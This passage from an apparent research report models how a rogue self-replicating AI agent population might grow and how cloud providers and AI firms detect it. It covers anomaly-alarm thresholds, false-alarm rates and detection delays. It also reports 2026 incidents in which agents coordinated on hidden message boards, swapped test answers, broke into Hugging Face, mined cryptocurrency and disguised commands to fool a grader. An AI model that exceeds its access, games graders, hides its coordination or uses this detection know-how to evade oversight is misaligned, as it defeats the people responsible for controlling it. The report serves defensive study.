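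If each instance adds an average of 0.66 new ones a day and losses are 60% a day, it adds R = 0.66 ÷ 0.60 = 1.1 instances on average before it is lost. A single starting instance then has a 91% chance of leaving no lasting population. With losses of 10% a day, R is 6.6 and the chance falls to 15%. These chances come from Kendall's result, which assumes that new instances arrive one at a time. If they instead arrived two at a time, at the same average rate, the chances would be 94% and 24%.

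Starting with more instances removes most of this risk. For n initial cases, *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability of dying out as 1/Rⁿ. With R at 1.1, a population that starts with ten instances dies out 39% of the time, and one that starts with 100 dies out less than 0.01% of the time. If ten instances escape separately instead, there is also a 61% chance that at least one takes hold. Bad luck is therefore more likely to delay growth than to prevent it if escapes keep happening.

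The chance that an outbreak dies out depends on how unevenly cases spread, as well as on the average. With R at 2, Kendall's formula gives a 50% chance, but Breban and Schneider point out that it is about 20% if the number of new cases per case follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for independent random events. More uneven spread raises the chance. Marziano, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)*, simulated a virus that a few patients pass to many others. Each case caused 2.12 more on average, yet over 70% of outbreaks died out within four months. Isolating more than half of the cases raised this share above 90%.

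AI agents may spread things just as unevenly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that pass between agents' memories and finds that a few agents do most of the spreading. The three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others. These attacks passed between agents that were already running, so they are only indirect evidence of how agents would multiply. If a few skilled or lucky instances created most of the new ones, a single instance would be more likely to fail than Kendall's formula implies.

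Chance also affects how soon surviving populations grow large. With R at 1.1, only about one start in 11 lasts. The growth equation gives the average size across all starts, including the failures, so once those have died out, the surviving population is about 11 times as large as the equation predicts. This puts it 3.5 doublings ahead, or 40 days at a doubling time of 11.6 days.

Even a population that cannot sustain itself may briefly look as if it is growing. When R is below one, a single instance leads on average to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − R) instances before the chain ends. At losses of 70% a day, R is 0.94 and the average total is 17 or 18. An investigator who found a dozen linked accounts could not tell from their number whether the population was about to grow rapidly or die out.

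### Running short of machines, money or tolerance

Crawley and Tanaka's cooperative model predicts unlimited growth above the critical population because it holds κ and μ constant. They note that κ should fall if machines or credentials become scarce, and that μ could rise if larger populations attract more attention. Either change can produce logistic growth, the same slowing that the worm equation in the previous section describes, but with a ceiling of K instances instead of the number of vulnerable machines.

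At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than it would be without a limit. At half the ceiling, it is half as fast. For a population that starts small, the extra delay in reaching a threshold S, measured in initial doubling times, is

log₂(1 ÷ (1 − S/K)).

If the ceiling is ten times the threshold, the delay is 0.15 doubling times. The delay rises to one doubling time if the ceiling is twice the threshold, and to 3.5 if it is only 10% above. If the ceiling is at or below the threshold, the population never crosses it. Uncertainty about the ceiling therefore affects whether the population becomes visible in the totals much more than when it does.

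Rising losses could stop growth while the population is still quite small. In the first example, the agents grow by 66% a day before losses. Suppose daily losses start at 10% and rise by ten percentage points for every 1,000 instances, as banks and providers learn to recognise the pattern. Growth would stop at 5,600 instances, which would use about 0.01% of the world's chips at one chip each. The agents would then be losing and replacing about 3,700 instances a day, which could keep fraud teams very busy without noticeably changing total computing use.

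*coderedv2 analysis*, by the internet measurement group CAIDA, shows that the Code Red worm grew exponentially for several hours, then slowed and departed from the growth model. It attributes this partly to people repairing or isolating infected computers, and partly to the worm's built-in stopping time. In *CRv2 August 1st dynamics*, Staniford (2001) estimated that when the worm returned on 1 August, each infected computer initially infected 0.7 others an hour, down from 1.8 in July. He inferred that a little less than half as many vulnerable computers remained. Repairs thus reduced both the number of computers the worm could infect and the speed at which it spread.

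### Faster variants

The average doubling time can also get shorter if some instances multiply faster and pass that advantage on. Cadotte gives an example in which 10% of a population leaves two successors each and the rest leave one. After one generation the faster variant makes up 18%. Its ratio to the slower one doubles every generation, so it reaches 64% after four. In general, if the faster variant starts at a fraction f and leaves g times as many successors, its share after t generations is

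f × gᵗ ÷ (1 − f + f × gᵗ).

The earlier a faster variant appears, the sooner the population would stand out. A population of 100 instances would reach the 50,000 threshold in 269 days if every instance doubled every 30 days, and in 134 days if every instance doubled every 15. If only one of the 100 doubled every 15 days, the population would reach the threshold in 225 days, about six weeks sooner than with none. By then the faster variant would make up 64% of the population, and the overall doubling time would have fallen to 18 days. An estimate based on the population's early growth would miss this acceleration.

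Selection cannot act on a population of exact copies. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that a lineage that copies itself perfectly no longer evolves, and copying a file of weights normally produces an identical file. But variation can still arise, because successors can also inherit instructions, working notes and tools, which agents can revise. If different people started the population with different models, it would vary from the beginning. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness even without new mutations. With a fixed set of variants, average fitness stops rising once the variant that replicates fastest has taken over.

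Variants can also outgrow others by surviving longer. Cadotte warns that detection favours descendants that evade it, so closing the most obvious accounts could gradually lower the loss rate among those that remain. In the first example, a variant that cut its daily losses from 60% to 50% would double every 4.3 days instead of every 11.6, without getting better at breaking into machines.

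## How providers tell unusual use from normal use

A cloud provider can look for a rogue agent population in total usage or in the behaviour of individual accounts. Total usage varies too much from day to day to reveal a small population. Individual accounts reveal more, but a large provider has so many of them that most alarms would be false.

### Why a small population does not show in the totals

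Suppose a provider's daily use typically varies by 2% around its average for ordinary reasons, and a rogue population adds 0.1%. (Both figures are invented.) The addition is a twentieth of the normal variation, so no single day would reveal it. Averaging over many days helps, because random ups and downs partly cancel, but the error in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of days. For the addition to be three times as large as that error, the provider needs

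days = (3 × daily variation ÷ addition)²,

which comes to 3,600 days, or almost ten years. Each doubling of the population divides the number of days by four.

| Further doublings | Addition to total use | Days needed to establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 3,600 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 225 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 14 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 4 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 1 |

A population that doubled every week would go from invisible to obvious in six weeks, while one that doubled every three months would take a year and a half. By then, it could be using a great many chips. In the earlier example of a provider with $100 billion in yearly revenue, 6.4% of that revenue would pay for about 290,000.

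The formula makes the provider's task look easier than it is because it assumes that each day's use is independent of the day before. In practice, a busy day is usually followed by another. If busy and quiet spells last about a week, each week counts as roughly one observation, so collecting 3,600 observations would take about 69 years.

To detect rogue agents from a rise in total use, a provider has to estimate what use would have been without them. This is hard when ordinary use is growing, because small forecasting errors build up quickly. If the provider expects ordinary use to double every nine months and it actually doubles every ten, the forecast will be 2.3% too high after three months. A rogue population using 2% of the total could fill most of that gap, making the forecast look about right.

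Seasonal patterns cause a similar problem. A provider can allow for quiet weekends by comparing Saturdays with other Saturdays, and it has 52 of them a year to compare. Christmas comes only once a year, and AI use has changed so much between years that the previous Christmas is a poor guide.

### What sets off an alarm on one account

Extra use that is too small to notice in a provider's total can be huge for a single customer. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, describes a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month. Thieves stole the team's API key, the code that lets software use a paid service, and ran up more than $82,000 in charges in 48 hours. The team's daily spending rose to nearly 7,000 times its normal level, an increase that is obvious without statistical analysis.

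Cloud companies offer alarms for jumps like this. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a tool that models each customer's spending pattern and checks for departures from it about three times a day. It needs at least ten days of past spending, and the billing data can arrive up to 24 hours late. By default, it sends an alert when spending is more than 40% above the expected amount and the excess is at least $100. Customers can change both limits.

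The percentage threshold makes the alarm much more sensitive on small accounts. A rented chip at $2.50 an hour costs $60 a day. If a customer normally spends $100 a day, one extra chip is a 60% increase, and the excess passes $100 on the second day. For a customer who normally spends $10,000 a day, it would take 67 extra chips to set off the default alarm.

The tool also allows for "weekly or monthly seasonality and natural growth", according to AWS. This helps avoid false alerts for growing businesses, but it may also lead the tool to treat slow, steady growth as normal. The tool does not cover models that other companies sell through AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, so customers who want alerts about those charges have to set up a separate budget.

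Google's alarms work on similar principles but react faster to AI use. According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, Google compares a project's costs with past spending. It sends alerts about its main AI services within 20 to 40 minutes of use, and alerts about a project's overall spending the next day. Customers can mark an alert as a real but expected increase, which helps the system adapt. A new product and a stolen key can produce the same spike in costs, so often only the customer can tell which one caused it.

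In July 2026 Google also began letting customers set a monthly spending cap on one service within a project, according to *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026). Google emails the customer at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then blocks further use until someone lifts the cap manually. Nambi writes that the cap guards against problems such as a runaway model, an infinite loop or a massive query, all of which can happen to a legitimate customer. Alarms for unusual AI spending will therefore often be caused by an ordinary agent that got stuck.

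These alerts all go to the account holder, because they are mainly meant to prevent surprise bills. They would help a company if a rogue agent stole its key, but if the agent had opened the account itself, the alerts would go to the agent.

For those accounts, the provider depends more on payment checks and complaints. A card company may refuse a stolen card when someone opens the account, or the card's owner may dispute the charge weeks later. Either would expose the bad payment, but not what the account was running. Identity checks can stop an agent earlier. The models that the AI Security Institute tested failed one such check.

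Providers learn of some abuse through complaints from outsiders. According to AWS's *Abuse reporting FAQs*, anyone can report attacks, spam or phishing from AWS machines, ideally with times, IP addresses and log extracts. AWS then notifies the customer concerned and works with them to fix the problem, suspending resources only in rare cases. This suits a business whose server has been hacked, but the notice would warn a rogue agent that someone had complained. A complaint also requires a victim who notices an attack, so an agent that did odd jobs and paid for its servers would probably never attract one.

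A company that runs the model itself has more evidence, because it can examine what the model was asked to do. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators found them. Reading requests can expose harmful accounts that may look normal on a bill, but the figure doesn't show how many such accounts Anthropic missed.

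### Why most alarms would be false

Most of the accounts an alarm flags can be legitimate even if it classifies almost every account correctly. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and rogue agents control 100 of them. Each day, its alarm flags 10% of the rogue accounts and 0.1% of the others. That makes 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of the flagged accounts are rogue. If each flagged account takes 15 minutes to check, the provider needs 32 people working eight-hour days to check them all.

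The share of alarms that are true rises as the rogue population grows. It reaches about 9% at 1,000 rogue accounts, 3.3 doublings later, and half at 10,000. But the provider's reviewers would have spent the earlier doublings mostly closing false cases, and might have learned to expect them.

A second source of evidence helps much sooner. Suppose the first alarm flags 10 rogue accounts and 1,000 ordinary ones. The provider then checks how those accounts pay, which flags half of the rogue accounts and 1% of the ordinary ones. If the two checks' errors are independent, both will flag 5 rogue accounts and 10 ordinary ones. One person can review those 15 accounts in four hours, and a third of them are rogue. However, the provider misses the other 5 rogue accounts that the first alarm found.

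Real attempts to detect AI agents have faced even worse odds. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a decoy server that researchers put on the internet to attract hackers. They planted hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary hacking program would ignore, and measured how quickly each visitor replied. In about three months, they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. A test that wrongly flagged 0.1% of attempts would have produced more than 8,000 false alarms alongside those eight. Agents have become much better at hacking since then, so their share of attempts is probably higher in December 2026.

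Even a weak alarm would soon catch a rogue account, though. If it has a 1% chance of flagging each of 100 rogue accounts on a given day, the chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

Over five days the chance is more than 99%. If the reviewer does not dismiss the alarm as another false one, the provider has detected one instance. But the reviewer has no particular reason to connect this account with the 99 others, so the provider still has not recognized the population.

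Closing 1% of a rogue population's accounts each day would stop its growth if it would otherwise double every ten weeks. If it would otherwise double every seven days, the closures would only lengthen the doubling time to 7.8 days.

The 63% figure holds only if each account's chance of being flagged is independent of the others', which is doubtful if all 100 run the same software. The alarm might miss all of them for weeks and then, after an update, flag dozens on the same day. In that case the provider would detect its first instance later but might recognise the population sooner, because dozens of similar accounts flagged together are much easier to connect than accounts flagged one at a time.

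### What mining and stolen AI access show

Criminals already use other people's computers on a large scale to mine cryptocurrency or to run AI models at the owner's expense. Both activities resemble what a rogue AI population might do, except that people direct them.

One cryptomining operation infected more than 3,400 servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. A population that started with one instance would reach that size in just under 12 doublings. If each server had one AI chip, together they would hold about 0.007% of the world's AI chips. Researchers therefore found an operation that was too small to show up in total computing use. It is harder to generalize from this case, because undetected operations do not make the news.

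Another mining campaign shows how a provider can link intrusions in separate accounts. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes thieves who began using stolen logins on 2 November 2025 and had mining software running within ten minutes of getting in. AWS's automated monitoring detected logins from an unusual network and location, commands that were unusual for the accounts, and connections to known mining sites. AWS engineers recognised a single campaign when they saw similar techniques in several customers' accounts.

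The same staff would find rogue agents harder to detect than mining programs, which connect to particular sites that a provider can list. An AI model answering requests on a rented chip is doing what most customers rent the chip for. The unusual login would still stand out if the agents had stolen the account, but not if they had opened it themselves.

Miners also compete for the machines that rogue agents might break into. In the second half of 2025, criminals were installing miners about 48 hours after a serious flaw in a popular web framework was disclosed, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). An owner who finds an unfamiliar program using all of a server's capacity will therefore probably suspect a miner and wipe the machine without investigating further.

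Stolen AI access is a closer comparison, because what the thieves take is the use of a model. Several cases in 2026 were expensive:

- Charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some of the cases that Google and its security firm Mandiant investigated, according to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*.
- Attackers broke into the hosting company Railway and stole its customers' AI keys, which led to about $740,000 of unauthorised use, as TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reported in November.
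- Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dealt with thefts that led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone discovered and stopped them.
- METR itself was a victim. METR (2026) reported that somebody stole one of its keys in March and used about $600,000 of credit over three weeks.

The table converts the daily cost of three cases into the number of H100s that the same money would rent at $2.50 an hour. The thieves would have used fewer chips than the table shows, since the price of AI access covers more than the hardware.

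| Case | Average charges a day | H100s the same money would rent | Doublings from one chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | $28,600 | 476 | 8.9 |
| Team in Mexico | $41,000 | 683 | 9.4 |
| Worst cases in Sugue's report | more than $100,000 | more than 1,667 | more than 10.7 |

The security company Sysdig had earlier estimated a worst case of $46,000 a day, which the thefts in Sugue's report more than doubled.

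The first sign of a stolen key is often the victim's bill. Unit 42 explains that many AI providers set no usage limit on accounts and charge at the end of each billing period, so the victim may learn of the theft only after the thief has used a great deal. If bills come monthly, a rogue population that doubled every week on stolen keys could double four times before the first victims saw a bill.

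METR received no bill that could have revealed the theft, because an AI developer had given it free credit. It also couldn't set a spending limit on the key. METR runs large experiments, so its staff were accustomed to heavy use and odd error messages. They discovered the theft only when they realised that none of their experiments explained a large increase in use. The thief used two-thirds as much a day as the thieves in Mexico, but METR's own use was so high that the theft took three weeks to stand out.

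Providers can't reliably tell who caused a bill from its size. Business Standard (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike has seen a growing number of attackers use a victim's AI access for their own purposes, while others generate activity just to make the bill larger. Many thieves resell the access they steal. Unit 42 describes "transfer stations", websites that sell cut-price access to AI models and can pass on tens of millions of requests a day. If a stolen key were suddenly used for thousands of unrelated requests, an investigator would suspect one of these resellers and would nearly always be right.

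Some victims have no bill to check because they run a model on their own hardware. Sysdig reports that researchers have found about 175,000 servers, in more than 130 countries, that make such models available to anyone on the internet. If an intruder used one of these servers, its owner might notice only that it had become slow. Techzine reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI systems between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

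In October 2026 Symantec, another security company, described an AI agent that searched for such systems. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent used hijacked models for its reasoning and was instructed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval. It had about 74 tools, and its tasks included finding new targets, stealing passwords, installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines after their owners had cleaned them.

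This agent was found because it sent its full instructions to a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service, so finding it did not require a bill or an unusual usage total. People had built and were running the agent, so it was not part of a rogue population, and the decoy did not carry out its commands. The case still shows that an agent without its own model can depend on many strangers' models.

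Decoys have an advantage over ordinary alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. They still attract a lot of routine scanning, and Symantec's received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. But an agent that asks a language model for help has to describe its task, and that description can reveal far more about the agent's purpose than its spending does.

### Who could connect cases at different providers

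A provider can compare its own customers' accounts, as AWS did with the mining campaign. If a population used 50 providers, someone would have to compare records between companies.

Providers could compare many more pairs of rogue accounts if they pooled the ones they found. Suppose 100 rogue accounts are spread evenly over 50 providers, each account has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm on a given day, and the agents replace any account that a provider closes. In a month the providers find about 30 rogue accounts, which make roughly 450 pairs if an investigator can see them all. If each provider compares only its own finds, there are about nine pairs in total, and most providers have none.

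Providers that pooled their alarms would also be pooling false ones. If each provider had 1,000 false alarms a day, the 30 rogue accounts would be mixed in with 1.5 million ordinary ones. Comparing alarms would therefore help only if providers looked for a sign that ordinary customers seldom share, such as the same rare file or cryptocurrency wallet.

Several kinds of organisation can see activity at more than one provider. Card companies process payments to all of them, and a model's developer may sell it through more than one cloud. The police can demand records, usually once they suspect a crime. Security firms work for victims who use different providers. The Google and Mandiant findings that Sugue reports come from incidents at several cloud and AI companies.

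Some organizations share what they find. Unit 42 passed its findings on stolen AI access to the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members use such information to protect their own customers. It also published 16 internet addresses and two websites linked to the thefts. AWS published the mining sites and software used in the campaign it reported. After its key was stolen, METR told the AI company concerned.

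Technical clues, such as an attacker's address, are easier to share than customer records. AWS, for example, does not tell people who report abuse which customer was responsible. A published address lets another company search its own logs for the same attacker without revealing a customer's name. But somebody has to find and analyse the first case before there is anything to publish, so an attacker that nobody has studied will not be listed.

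Even an investigator who linked 30 accounts through the same software would most likely conclude that a criminal group, rather than a rogue population, was behind them, because that has been the usual explanation. Evidence that no person was in charge would have to come from somewhere else, such as the agents' messages to each other or instructions like those Symantec's decoy captured.

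## How long real cases went unnoticed

In 2026, investigators obtained tens of thousands of messages that AI agents had written to one another without permission. None of these groups of agents was a self-sustaining population, so the cases are evidence of how long people take to notice misbehaving agents, but not of how fast a rogue population would grow.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

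The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated using a method that other agents had discovered two months earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that on 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on Artifactory, a server that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. The note asked other agents to upload a missing file that the agent needed. Other agents found the note, added their own, and came to use the server as a message board.

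The table shows when people at OpenAI noticed something, counting from that first note.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the first note | What they noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | 14 | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | 46 | A security tool reported a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
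| 5 July | 54 | Heavy agent activity had knocked the server out, and responders found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | 68 | A security tool reported unusual activity involving the server's access permissions | Responders began stopping the test that day |
| 20 July | 69 | Passwords and keys that the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

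The length of the delay depends on which event counts as the start. An agent wrote a stray file to the server on 20 April, 91 days before OpenAI made the connection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a new message board, which they set up after the rebuild on 8 July, 12 days before OpenAI made the connection.

OpenAI staff detected parts of the activity several times before anyone recognised its full extent. By 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

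The signs may have been easier to dismiss because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack. A network scan during the test therefore had a fairly innocent explanation. METR had earlier found that a company could expose a large rogue deployment if it actively investigated, but for most of these ten weeks OpenAI was not investigating on that scale.

About 1,200 agents used the July message board between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message.

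The agents on the board came from tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched for its tests, and more joined when OpenAI started new batches, so the population was not multiplying on its own. The figures show how quickly agents that are already running can find one another, which could matter when a swarm is first forming.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner than OpenAI. By OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last recorded action on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after security staff had cut network access. The two events were about 58 hours apart. Hugging Face had an advantage because the agents had no legitimate reason to be in its systems.

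Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits an alarm system with flagging the break-in by combining several signals. The system uses a language model to sort real warnings from routine ones. But noze reports that security tools had produced signals during the attack that nobody put together in time, partly because the alerts' priority was too low.

By 16 July Hugging Face had worked out from its logs that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, and it reported the break-in to the police. It did not know where the agents came from or which model they ran. It wrote that the "attacker" might have used a hacked commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

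The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had also come across the name of OpenAI's server and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Investigators of a rogue agent population might have no developer with matching records to contact.

Even a thorough search can miss something small. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model family mainly responsible. They then found another version handling little traffic and shut it down on 29 July.

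### The abandoned German wiki

While some agents were leaving notes on OpenAI's server, others were doing much the same in public on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The technology site tbreak reports that agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. The agents used the wiki to swap test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

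The number of agents is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents chose themselves, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared one. Other reports put the number of edits between 15,000 and 17,000.

The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after the first one, and treated them as spam, according to Business Today (2026). By mid-June the agents were making thousands of edits a week. On 19 June they noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they created backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ". For a time the agents added some 400 pages a day, roughly four for every one that the moderator removed.

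The edits stopped on 22 June, probably not because of the moderator's deletions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits ended abruptly after people or organisations with ties to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers who studied the wiki inferred that OpenAI employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, someone at the company knew about the agents within about 29 days.

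That inference is hard to reconcile with a 4 September article, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Both accounts could be right if the people who stopped the agents in June did not immediately tell senior staff, as seems to have happened with the message board on OpenAI's own server. OpenAI's public statement did not make clear when it found out.

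Outside researchers found the messages in late August, about three months after the first edit, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They recognised the agents by their speed, their focus on the kind of technical questions AI companies use in tests, and names such as "OpenAIResearcher". Server logs also showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

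The next discoveries took hours. Soon after the report appeared, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the report's data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most had only a handful of posts and much of the activity was unconfirmed. The sites included a high-school chemistry wiki from 2008 and a hobbyists' site about text-editing software, according to Reuters.

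After the first discovery, the agents' shared habits made the rest easier to find, though it also helped that the volunteers were searching public pages. The volunteers still could not tell who was running most of the agents they found.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

In December 2025, scientists linked with Alibaba reported that an agent had mined cryptocurrency. According to their paper, a cloud firewall alerted them to forbidden traffic from their training servers, some of it typical of mining. They first suspected a break-in or a wrong setting. When the alerts kept coming, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent running code.

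The paper gives no count of the agents involved and no start date for the mining, so readers cannot work out how long it went unnoticed. The team needed the firewall's records to see that something was wrong and the training records to see that an agent was responsible.

### Which signs gave the agents away

People discovered these cases by noticing a network scan, a server that stopped working, misuse of access permissions, stolen credentials, spam on a quiet website and mining traffic, rather than a surge in total computing use.

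The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's July message board would have been almost impossible to see in the company's total computing use. OpenAI does not publish the real figures, but if each copy of the model needed eight H100s and served 48 agents, the group would have used 200 chips, or about 0.01% of the computing OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. With a separate copy for each agent, it would have used 9,600 chips, or 0.6%. OpenAI had planned to run the agents anyway, so their presence on the message board required no extra chips.

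These cases suggest that people will notice something else before a rise in a provider's total, at least when there are only a thousand or so agents and they are breaking into systems. Totals may still be useful, because a rogue population that rented chips would add to its provider's total.

Local surges came closer to exposing the agents. The server failure on 4 July led responders to discover that agents had administrator access. Edits to the wiki increased tens of thousands of times over, from about two a year to thousands a week. The moderator noticed but took the posts for spam, which is nearly always the right explanation on an abandoned wiki.

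Unusual network traffic can lead to a much faster response. OpenAI describes a separate incident in which its models misbehaved during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. That hour does not include any time the activity went on before it was detected.

### How far a population could grow during such delays

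Security firms call the time between an intruder's entry and its detection "dwell time." Mandiant reported a median of 11 days for the break-ins it investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when the victim discovered the intruder, 26 when an outsider did, and 5 when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom. A rogue population would have little reason to announce itself.

The table compares delays from the 2026 cases with the 11-day median. The last two columns show how much a rogue population would grow over each period if it doubled every eight days or every 45 days, the two rates from the analysis of Ånestrand's scenario.

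| Delay | Days | Growth, doubling every 8 days | Growth, doubling every 45 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, from first data taken to network access cut | 2.4 | 1.2-fold | 1.04-fold |
| Wiki, from first edit to the moderator noticing spam | 9 | 2.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| Median break-in in 2024, from entry to detection | 11 | 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| OpenAI's server, from first note to a team seeing the board in use | 14 | 3.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
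| Wiki, from first edit to the edits stopping | 29 | 12-fold | 1.6-fold |
| OpenAI's server, from first note to the link with Hugging Face | 69 | 395-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Wiki, from first edit to public report | 103 | 7,500-fold | 4.9-fold |

People first detected the agents about as quickly as they usually detect human intruders, but took several times longer to recognize what they had found. Dwell time for human intruders doesn't include a similar delay, because it ends at detection, even if nobody ever finds out who the intruder was or where else they had been.

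In the 55 days between the first detection on OpenAI's server and the link with Hugging Face, a population would grow 117-fold if it doubled every eight days, but only about 2.3-fold if it doubled every 45 days.

### The cases nobody has found

These delays come only from discovered cases, so they are probably shorter than the typical delay. For example, a case that began in May 2026 can already be in the record if it was discovered within two weeks, but not if it takes two years to discover.

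The size of this bias can be estimated under simple assumptions. Suppose that cases have begun at a steady rate for T days and that each has the same chance of discovery every day, with an average delay of m days. The fraction discovered so far is then

1 − (m ÷ T) × (1 − e^(−T/m)).

The table counts T from 20 April 2026, the date of the first stray file on OpenAI's server, so T is 229 days by 5 December.

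| True average delay | Cases discovered by 5 December | Average delay among the discovered cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 87% | 26 days |
| 3 months | 64% | 50 days |
| 1 year | 26% | 69 days |
| 5 years | 6% | 75 days |

If the true average time to discovery were five years instead of three months, the average among discovered cases would be only 25 days longer. The actual cases took 69 days and about three months to recognise, so they fit a true average of five years as well as one of a few months. A five-year average would, however, mean about 15 undiscovered cases for every known one. If new cases have become more common as agents have improved, the observed average understates the true one even more, because more cases began too recently to have been discovered after a long delay.

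Some incidents were discovered only because someone later reviewed the records. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed its own records after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list drawn mostly from public reports, cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

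The known agents also drew attention to themselves, so these cases are an even poorer guide to agents that quietly do odd jobs.

The public record may leave out many very short delays as well as the very long ones, because a company that stops a misbehaving agent within minutes may never mention it, while a ten-week failure that ends in a break-in makes the news. The missing long delays matter more for a rogue population, since an instance stopped within minutes has little time to add others.

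Delays inside AI companies may become shorter. OpenAI has since expanded its automated reading of models' written reasoning, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. It estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which is at least nine days before the alert that finally led it to stop the test. However, Nolan reports that OpenAI found that the written reasoning of Astra, a newer model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

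Agents may also become better at hiding. METR found that the agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. They were trying to fool an automated grader, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. A rogue population would have more reason to deceive people.
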